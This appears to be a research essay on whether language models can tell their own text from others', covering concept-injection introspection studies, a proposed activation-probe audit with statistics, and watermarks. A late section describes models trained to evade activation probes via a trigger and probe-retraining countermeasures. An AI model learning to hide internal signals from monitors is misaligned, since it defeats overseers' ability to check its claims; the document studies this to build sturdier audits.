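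Longer and more realistic transcripts added cues unrelated to style or intention. On software-repair tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim successful attempts than failed ones. In one set of transcripts, the testing software added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence of who wrote the text, and removing them substantially changed how often models disowned the text. A probe trained on such transcripts could learn to detect success or stray tags and still appear to recognise authorship.

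Claude Opus 4.6 shows that a model's bias toward one answer can hide how well it tells texts apart. On the software tasks, it answered "not me" almost regardless of the author, even for most of its own successful work. In another test, 14 models read the same conversations, some of which had an assistant turn replaced. Opus 4.6 had the best AUROC, 0.80, so it could rank original and replaced turns fairly well on this different task.

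When Wang and colleagues asked models only to continue a conversation with a replaced turn, the models almost never remarked on the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. A model's failure to object is therefore poor evidence that it accepts a text as its own. The researchers studied only the models' behaviour, so their results don't show whether any model compared the text with a stored intention.

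### Intention or irregularity?

A model that disowns "bread" may have noticed only that something is odd. Researchers have debated this possibility mainly over another of Lindsey's experiments, which has no inserted reply. Lindsey told Claude that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. There were no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

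Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that a model could succeed at this by detecting any irregularity, without distinguishing a change in its internal state from a change in its input. They added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. When the only options were an injected thought or no intervention, Llama-3.1-70B reported many injections with very few false alarms, much as Claude had. But it also reported injections when only the prompt had changed.

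The models could then choose a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose the injected thought. Gemma 3 27B mostly answered that nothing had happened, and Qwen2.5-72B hardly reacted to either kind of change. None of the three could reliably tell an injected thought from manipulated text.

This result weakens the case for introspection, but the test may be a poor measure of access to internal states. The manipulated text was in the prompt, so a model could have identified it just by reading. Llama's failure to do so suggests that it had trouble with the categories. Being told to be obsessed with a concept may also change a model's activations in much the same way as an injection does, so a model that could read its own activations might report the same thing in both cases.

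Singh and colleagues make a second argument that doesn't depend on these results. Everything a language model does involves its internal states, including deciding whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. They would reserve the term for a second process that monitors the one doing the task, and they argue that behavioural tests alone can't show that such a process exists. They also cite Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who argue that models can often detect that a concept has been injected without identifying it, and then guess common words such as "apple".

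Replications of concept injection answer part of the objection. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed an earlier exchange with fixed wording, then stopped the injection before asking the model whether a concept had been injected. The text was the same with and without the injection, so the model could only have detected it through the stored keys and values. When the model was asked a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included a document explaining how a model might access earlier activations, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

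Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect, and the model could often pick the injected concept from a list of nine. With the most favourable prompt, it identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, but it never identified "cats" or "bread". Detecting only that something was wrong would not be enough to name the concept, so at least some information about the content must survive in the cache and reach the answer.

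Other results from the same study fit the objection better. Injections barely changed the answers to simple factual questions, but they shifted answers to questions that often mislead the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. Under some prompts, these answers shifted more than answers to the question about injection. Accuracy also depended on wording, ranging from 50.1% to 84% across 24 prompts, and was highest with a vague question accompanied by meaningless filler text. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing.

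*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the simpler explanation that some concept vectors merely push a model towards "yes". If a single direction did this, subtracting concept A from concept B and doing the reverse would give opposite vectors, which should not both trigger a detection. In Gemma 3 27B, both did so for 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts. The researchers traced the detections to a process with two stages, in which features in the layers soon after the injection respond to disturbances in many directions and then suppress later features that otherwise make the model answer "no".

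This mechanism comes from chat training. The base version of Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there had been one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability to tell the difference appeared only with DPO, which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers. DPO was also the stage at which OLMo-3 32B's entropy became lower on its own text outside its own turn. The match could be a coincidence, but it is a reason to look for both effects in the same copies of a model.

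Training may also discourage models from reporting what they detect. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that Qwen's answers also understated what its activations contained. When they read its likely answer at each layer after an injection, "yes" became very probable around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then became less probable in the last few.

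This does not fully settle the dispute. Singh and colleagues reply that the mechanism in Gemma could still be an ordinary anomaly detector, and Lindsey also lists anomaly detection as a possible explanation. The two sides largely agree that models can react to altered activations, but they disagree about whether that reaction counts as a model monitoring its own states.

The objection is weaker against the "bread" experiment. An injection is itself an irregularity, so a mechanism that only detects irregularities should make Claude more suspicious of the inserted word. Instead, Claude became more willing to accept the word when the injected concept matched it. Such a mechanism can't produce this result, because Claude's answer depended on whether the word and the concept agreed. But an ordinary reader also checks whether a word agrees with its context, so the result doesn't establish introspection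 in the strict sense that Singh and colleagues have in mind.

Checking a reply against the model's earlier intention can expose a reply that the model would not have given, but it will pass one from a closely related model that tends to answer the same way. The check may also do more to defeat authorship claims than to support them. Li and colleagues found that some models attribute text in their own turn to themselves even when they didn't write it. If these models claim such text by default and withdraw the claim only when they detect a mismatch, a true claim would have the same cause as a false claim about a prefilled reply. Researchers could test this by measuring how closely the stored intention matches the reply, both for prefilled replies that a model confidently accepts and for its own.

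## What an audit of stated authorship would need

To find out whether activations can separate a model's true authorship claims from its false ones, researchers would have to hold the model's answer constant and vary who wrote the text. The experiment has six steps.

1. Have the model under test and several other authors respond to the same requests, and log who produced each text.
2. Match the texts for length, topic and format.
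3. Quote each text to the model by itself and ask whether the model wrote it.
4. Keep only the texts that the model claims with a probability above a threshold fixed in advance.
5. Train a probe to separate the true claims from the false ones.
6. Test the probe on new topics, prompts and authors, and compare it with simpler methods on the same claims.

The fourth step makes the experiment expensive, because some models make few confident claims about other authors' texts.

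### Collecting the texts

For each text the model wrote, the log should contain the version of the weights, the full prompt, the sampling settings and the exact tokens. Human texts should be older than the first chatbots, since more recent ones may contain sentences a chatbot wrote.

An audit could copy the design of Bai and colleagues, who had each of ten models judge texts by all ten. If models claim a text only because it is well written, the claim by the model that wrote it will be true, but up to nine others will be false. This lets an audit distinguish a response to good writing from self-recognition.

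Matching texts for length and format leaves most of the evidence of authorship in place. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of four open chat models had written a reply, using only the words. Its accuracy was 96.3% on the original replies, 93.0% when the team told the models to write one paragraph of at most 100 words, and 91.4% when the team asked for plain text without lists or bold type. Researchers should check that length and format still match after the fourth step, because if a model tends to claim long texts, the texts it falsely claims will be long too.

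The audit must compare the model's text with text from sister models, meaning others in the same family. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, pairs each model's continuation of a short opening only with the human original, so a model that can spot machine text could pass without knowing its own style. Sister models are much harder to tell apart. Sun and colleagues' classifier identified the right one of four Qwen2.5 sizes in 59.8% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), a simpler classifier found the right model family for 80.4% of texts but the right model for only 49.6%.

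For some models, texts by related models are also the only good source of false authorship claims. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct almost never claims to have written human summaries but readily claims those of its base version. The wording of such texts may well show which model wrote them, since Sun and colleagues' classifier distinguished texts by the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B with 96.8% accuracy. But in most of their tests, base models continued web pages while chat models answered questions. If that was also true of the Qwen test, the classifier may have partly detected the difference in task.

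An audit could usefully borrow two tasks from *AwarenessBench*. Each gives the model two texts, labelled as the work of Entity 1 and Entity 2, one of which the model wrote. In one task the model must identify which entity it is, and in the other it must match two new texts to the same entities. A model that succeeds only at the second can tell the styles apart but can't identify its own.

### Fixing the choices in advance

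Researchers would need a separate pilot set to choose the confidence threshold and the layer and tokens for the probe. Otherwise they could try every layer and report only the best result. With 200 true and 100 false claims, the best of 80 independent attempts would typically have an AUROC of about 0.59 even if there were no signal. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real inflation would be smaller, but a reported 0.59 would still be weak evidence of a signal.

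The wording of the question needs the same care, since rewording it reversed many of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's confident judgments. Researchers could ask about each text in several ways, including "Did someone else write this?", and count a claim as confident only if it passes the threshold under every wording. A model that merely tends to answer "yes" would then contradict itself, and its claims would not count.

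An audit should ask the authorship question after the text. A language model processes its input from left to right, so its activations on the text can't depend on a question that comes later. A probe on those activations can't be copying an answer the model is about to give, though it may still pick up features that make the model likely to claim a text.

Each training example is a confident claim about authorship, labelled with who actually wrote the text. A model like Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, and a linear probe with that many weights can fit almost any labelling of 300 claims perfectly, so only its score on claims it was not trained on is informative. To check the probe, researchers can shuffle the labels and retrain it, which should bring that score down to 0.5.

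The final test should use claims from topics, prompts and authors that are absent from the training set. New authors will probably be the hardest. Sun and colleagues' classifier still scored between 88% and 99% on a different collection of prompts, but it was choosing among the same four models. The summary classifier for Llama-3.1-8B attributed nearly all the summaries by Ministral, an unfamiliar author, to Llama.

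### What the activations have to beat

The first baseline is the exact probability the model assigns to its answer. Claims above the confidence threshold can still differ widely in confidence. A probability of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, and 0.9999 to odds of 9,999 to 1. If true claims tend to have higher probabilities, an auditor can rank claims by probability without using the model's activations.

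The second is perplexity. With the original article and instructions in the context, it separated a model's own summaries from human ones almost as well as the activation classifier in *LLM Self-Recognition*. Researchers should therefore calculate perplexity with and without that context. If they also have the weights of a sister model, they can add the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the text.

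The third baseline, and probably the hardest to beat, is a text classifier that never sees the model's internals. Singh and colleagues found that classifiers given only the input could predict labels computed from models' activations as well as the models themselves could. In earlier experiments, the models had learned to predict these labels from examples, which looked like evidence of self-monitoring. When Singh and colleagues changed the labels so that the meaning of the task no longer helped, the models performed closer to chance.

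Because the tokens determine the activations, a probe can't have more evidence of authorship than the text and its context contain. If a probe beats a text classifier, the model must have put the evidence into a form that is easier to read, for example by comparing each word with its own prediction. The result also depends on how good the text classifier is. Sun and colleagues trained theirs on 10,000 texts per model, and it did worse with fewer. A fair test would include one text classifier trained on the same claims as the probe and another trained on as much text by the same authors as researchers can collect.

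### How many claims the test needs

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error of an AUROC, which measures how much it would vary between samples of the same size. Let A be the AUROC, n the number of true claims and m the number of false ones:

SE = √{ [A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (m − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n × m) }

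Q₁ is the chance that two random true claims both score higher than a random false one. Q₂ is the chance that one random true claim scores higher than two random false ones. Hanley and McNeil approximate them from A alone:

Q₁ = A / (2 − A)  and  Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

If A is 0.70, then Q₁ is 0.538, Q₂ is 0.576 and A² is 0.49. With 200 true and 100 false claims, the sum in square brackets is 0.21 + 9.64 + 8.56, or 18.41. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.030. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 0.64 to 0.76.

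| True claims | False claims | Standard error | 95% interval around 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 25 | 0.049 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.030 | 0.64 to 0.76 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 0.023 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| 800 | 400 | 0.015 | 0.67 to 0.73 |

Collecting ten times as many true claims helps only a little if the number of false claims stays at 100. If a model reads texts it didn't write and confidently claims 10% of them as its own, it has to read about 1,000 to produce 100 false claims. At a rate of 1%, it has to read about 10,000.

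A sample of 200 and 100 is enough to show that an AUROC of 0.70 is better than chance, but it may not show that the probe beats a good baseline. Hanley and McNeil calculate that, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.70 and 0.75, each method needs 652 cases of each kind, or 158 for a difference between 0.70 and 0.80. These figures assume that the two methods score separate sets of cases. In an audit, both would score the same claims, which allows a more powerful paired comparison, so fewer cases should be enough.

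The formula also treats every claim as independent. Ten texts written for one request share a topic and often whole phrases, so they provide less information than ten independent texts. Researchers can account for this by repeatedly resampling whole requests, with all their texts, and recalculating the AUROC each time.

### What each result would mean

| Result among confident claims | Interpretation |
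|---|---|
| The probe is close to 0.5 | A simple classifier finds no usable source signal where the probe reads |
| The probe beats 0.5 but not the answer probability | True claims are more confident than false ones, and the output already shows it |
| The probe beats the output measures but not the text classifier | The wording identifies the author, and an auditor can do without the activations |
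| The probe rejects false claims to human texts but not to sister models' texts | It has learned to detect machine text |
| The probe works only for authors in its training set | It has learned those authors' styles, not how the model differs from others in general |
| The probe beats every baseline, including on new authors | The model's internal processing makes evidence of authorship easier to read |

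A score of 0.5 would not rule out a weak signal, because with 200 true and 100 false claims, the interval around it runs from 0.43 to 0.57. A more complex probe or a different layer might also reveal a signal. Researchers should report results separately for each foreign author, since a high average could come entirely from those whose text is easy to tell apart from the model's.

Studies of confident factual errors, such as Wang's, give some reason to expect a probe to outperform the output measures. They give much less reason to expect it to outperform a text classifier, because a text's wording reveals far more about who wrote it than a short factual answer's wording reveals about whether the answer is true.

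### Testing what caused the claim

A probe that beat every baseline would still only identify true claims, and a true claim can be confabulated. The model may have answered "yes" because a text was polite, while the probe detected traces of phrasing that did not affect its answer. To call a claim genuine, researchers have to change the source signal and check whether the claim changes too.

One way is to swap the signal between matched texts. Let v be the direction that the probe reads, scaled to a length of 1, and let p be the value along v when the model reads the matched text by another author. While the model reads its own text, researchers replace the value along v with p and leave the rest of the activations h alone:

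h′ = h + (p − h · v) v

If the model relies on this signal, giving its own text the value of a text it didn't write should turn some of its true claims of authorship into denials. The reverse swap should turn some denials into claims. Swapping keeps the activations within their normal range along v, whereas a strong push moves them outside it. With a strong enough push, Llama-3-8B-Instruct claimed to have written almost any text.

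Suppose the swap turns 80 of 200 true claims into denials, while changes of the same size in random directions do so for 10. Then about 70 claims, or 35%, seem to have depended on the signal. Comparing the model's answers about matched texts can only estimate this share, but the swap also suggests which claims were genuine. These are the claims that change with the swap and with none of the random edits.

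Researchers would also have to check that the swap had not just made the model more likely to answer "no" to any question. They could reverse the question, ask an unrelated yes/no question, and ask about the text's content to make sure the model can still read it.

If the claims don't change, the model may not use the signal, or it may encode the same evidence in other directions. Researchers can look for those directions by removing the first one, training a new probe and repeating until no probe succeeds. They can then swap all the directions at once.

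In a second experiment, researchers have another model reword text that the tested model wrote, keeping its content. This should lower both the probe's score and the rate of authorship claims. They then show the tested model the reworded text again, but restore the source signal to its original value. If the claims return, style affects the answer through that signal; if they don't, the rewording reduced the claims in some other way.

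Surprise would be a natural signal to test, because Asvin G. and Lindsey have found directions for it and shown that changing them affects the model's uncertainty. Researchers could set the surprise signal on the tokens of a human text to values typical of the model's own writing, then ask the model who wrote the text.

These tests would show that evidence of authorship caused a claim, but not that the model monitors its own states, which Singh and colleagues require for introspection. The tests also depend on nobody having tampered with the activations beforehand, so an auditor should run the conversation through an untouched copy of the model.

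### Using a probe outside the laboratory

A probe requires access to the model's weights, or to a service that returns its activations. Anyone can run an open model, but for Claude, GPT or Gemini the developer would have to run the audit or give an outsider access. Computing power is less of an obstacle than access. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, collecting the activations for a text took 21% as long as generating it.

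Mistakes in such an audit can harm people. According to OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, ChatGPT may make up an answer to "Did you write this essay?", and its answers are not reliable evidence of authorship. If a teacher asks anyway and a probe wrongly confirms the chatbot's "yes", the student faces an accusation that appears to have scientific support. On another help page, OpenAI says its research did not find detectors of AI text reliable enough for judgments that could have lasting consequences for students.

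A probe with an AUROC of 0.70 would be nearly useless for an audit. Suppose its scores for true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width, and the auditor will let it confirm only 1% of false claims. The probe would then confirm about 6% of the true ones. Even with an AUROC of 0.95, it would confirm only half. A smaller share of its confirmations would be correct if the model had written few of the texts.

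An update to the model can invalidate a probe. New weights produce different activations, so the direction the probe learned may no longer mean the same thing. The update also changes which texts are the model's own, because the previous version now counts as a different, though closely related, model. Developers would have to repeat the test for each version. Watermarking slightly changes a model's choice of words, so a probe trained on watermarked text could learn to detect the watermark and then fail on text the model wrote before watermarking began.

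Many real texts have more than one author. If a person drafts a press release and Claude tidies it up, Claude may have generated every token of the final version, although the facts and most of the phrasing came from the person. A log would record the text as Claude's, but few people would call Claude its author. *Beyond Via* (2026) used a text classifier to identify which language model had polished the abstracts of academic papers. The classifier was right about 80% to 90% of the time with two models to choose from and about 60% with four, and it often mistook human text for a model's. An auditor would do better to say which passages a model generated than to give one verdict on the whole text, and the probe's training data would need labels for each passage too.

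### Models that learn to evade a probe

A probe may stop working if developers train a model against it. If they penalise false authorship claims that the probe detects, the model could learn to make fewer false claims or to make them without being detected.

*Neural Chameleons* (2025) shows that this kind of evasion can spread to probes not used in training. The researchers trained Gemma-2-9B to evade probes for 11 harmless concepts, such as HTML, Finnish and a joking tone, whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. They then tested the model against probes for safety-related concepts left out of the training. At a 1% false-positive rate, these probes detected significantly fewer cases when the trigger was present. Keeping an authorship probe secret from the developers who train the model would therefore not guarantee that it keeps working.

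Retraining the probe may restore its detection rate. *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) replaced part of a probe's training data with text from a model that had learned through reinforcement learning to evade the probe. Replacing 5% of the data was enough, and replacing more did not raise the detection rate further.

For authorship, those examples would have to be new claims that the auditor already knows to be true or false, so even a probe meant to work without logs would need logs for maintenance. Neither experiment tested authorship probes. The second experiment's result is encouraging only if auditors notice that the model has changed, and to notice, they would have to keep testing the probe on newly logged texts.

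### Logs, signatures and watermarks

If a provider stores every reply, a simpler way to find out whether its model wrote a text is to search the log for the conversation it came from. This search doesn't depend on the model's style, and it can distinguish two copies of the same model. The log must also store users' messages, separately from replies, to show when a chatbot has only repeated something a user gave it, such as a student's essay.

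Storing full conversations reduces users' privacy. A provider could instead store a short code, or hash, calculated from each reply, but changing one character of the reply would produce a different hash. The provider may also have deleted its logs, or the person who needs them may not trust the provider to report them honestly.

Digital signatures can prove where a file came from and whether anyone has altered it. Shivam reports in *Anthropic's Claude will invisibly watermark AI-generated text* that Anthropic plans to attach signed metadata to images and other files that Claude generates. Copied text loses such metadata, as ETV Bharat notes in *How AI-Generated Text Can Be Detected Using Invisible Watermarks* (2026), so providers have to mark the words themselves.

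A text watermark does this by influencing which word the model picks when several would do. Simons (2026), in *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text*, reports that Claude's is based on Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text and applies to such low-stakes choices. In a simplified version, a secret rule marks half of the suitable words at each choice, and the model picks a marked word 60% of the time instead of 50%. After n choices, the expected excess is

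0.1 / (0.5 / √n) = 0.2√n standard errors

This is 1 with 25 choices, which chance could easily produce, and 4 with 400 choices, which is strong evidence. Short texts therefore can't carry a reliable mark. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the experts who drafted the EU's rules discussed a threshold of 200 tokens with the main providers.

Watermarks are becoming common because the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content since 2 August 2026. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) describes the voluntary code that providers can sign to help show that they comply. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the section for providers, and Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic has too. Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024. OpenAI had dropped its plans for a watermark after almost 30%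 of surveyed ChatGPT users said they would use the product less if it had one.

Watermarks provide evidence on a narrower question than "Did you write this?" Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the mark as a way to estimate how likely it is that Claude was involved in writing a text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that Claude could leave its mark on a press release it only translated or formatted. The mark can't be traced to a person, organisation or conversation.

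A missing watermark proves little either. According to Shivam, Anthropic warns that its mark may be undetectable after heavy editing, paraphrasing, translation or mixing with other text. The requirement covers Anthropic's new models from launch. Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks* reports, however, that systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to comply and that nobody has to mark older content. People who run open models themselves can also generate text without a watermark.

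An activation probe would help in only some of these gaps. A short text contains too little evidence of its author for a probe to do much, and heavy editing removes natural style along with the watermark. For a private model such as Claude, usually only the developer has access to the weights, and it may also have logs. A probe would be most useful for a long, unedited and unmarked text from an open model, with a short list of other possible authors, though a text classifier might do as well even there. National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union* reports that the EU code also makes forensic detection mechanisms optional and acknowledges that they are not yet mature enough to meet the law's quality requirements.

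Records can identify a text's true author, but they can't show why a model falsely claimed to have written it. If the model claimed a sister model's text because the two write alike, training it on examples from both might teach it to tell them apart. If it tends to answer "yes" whatever it reads, the developer would have to correct that bias instead. Interventions on the activations could show which of the two problems the model has.
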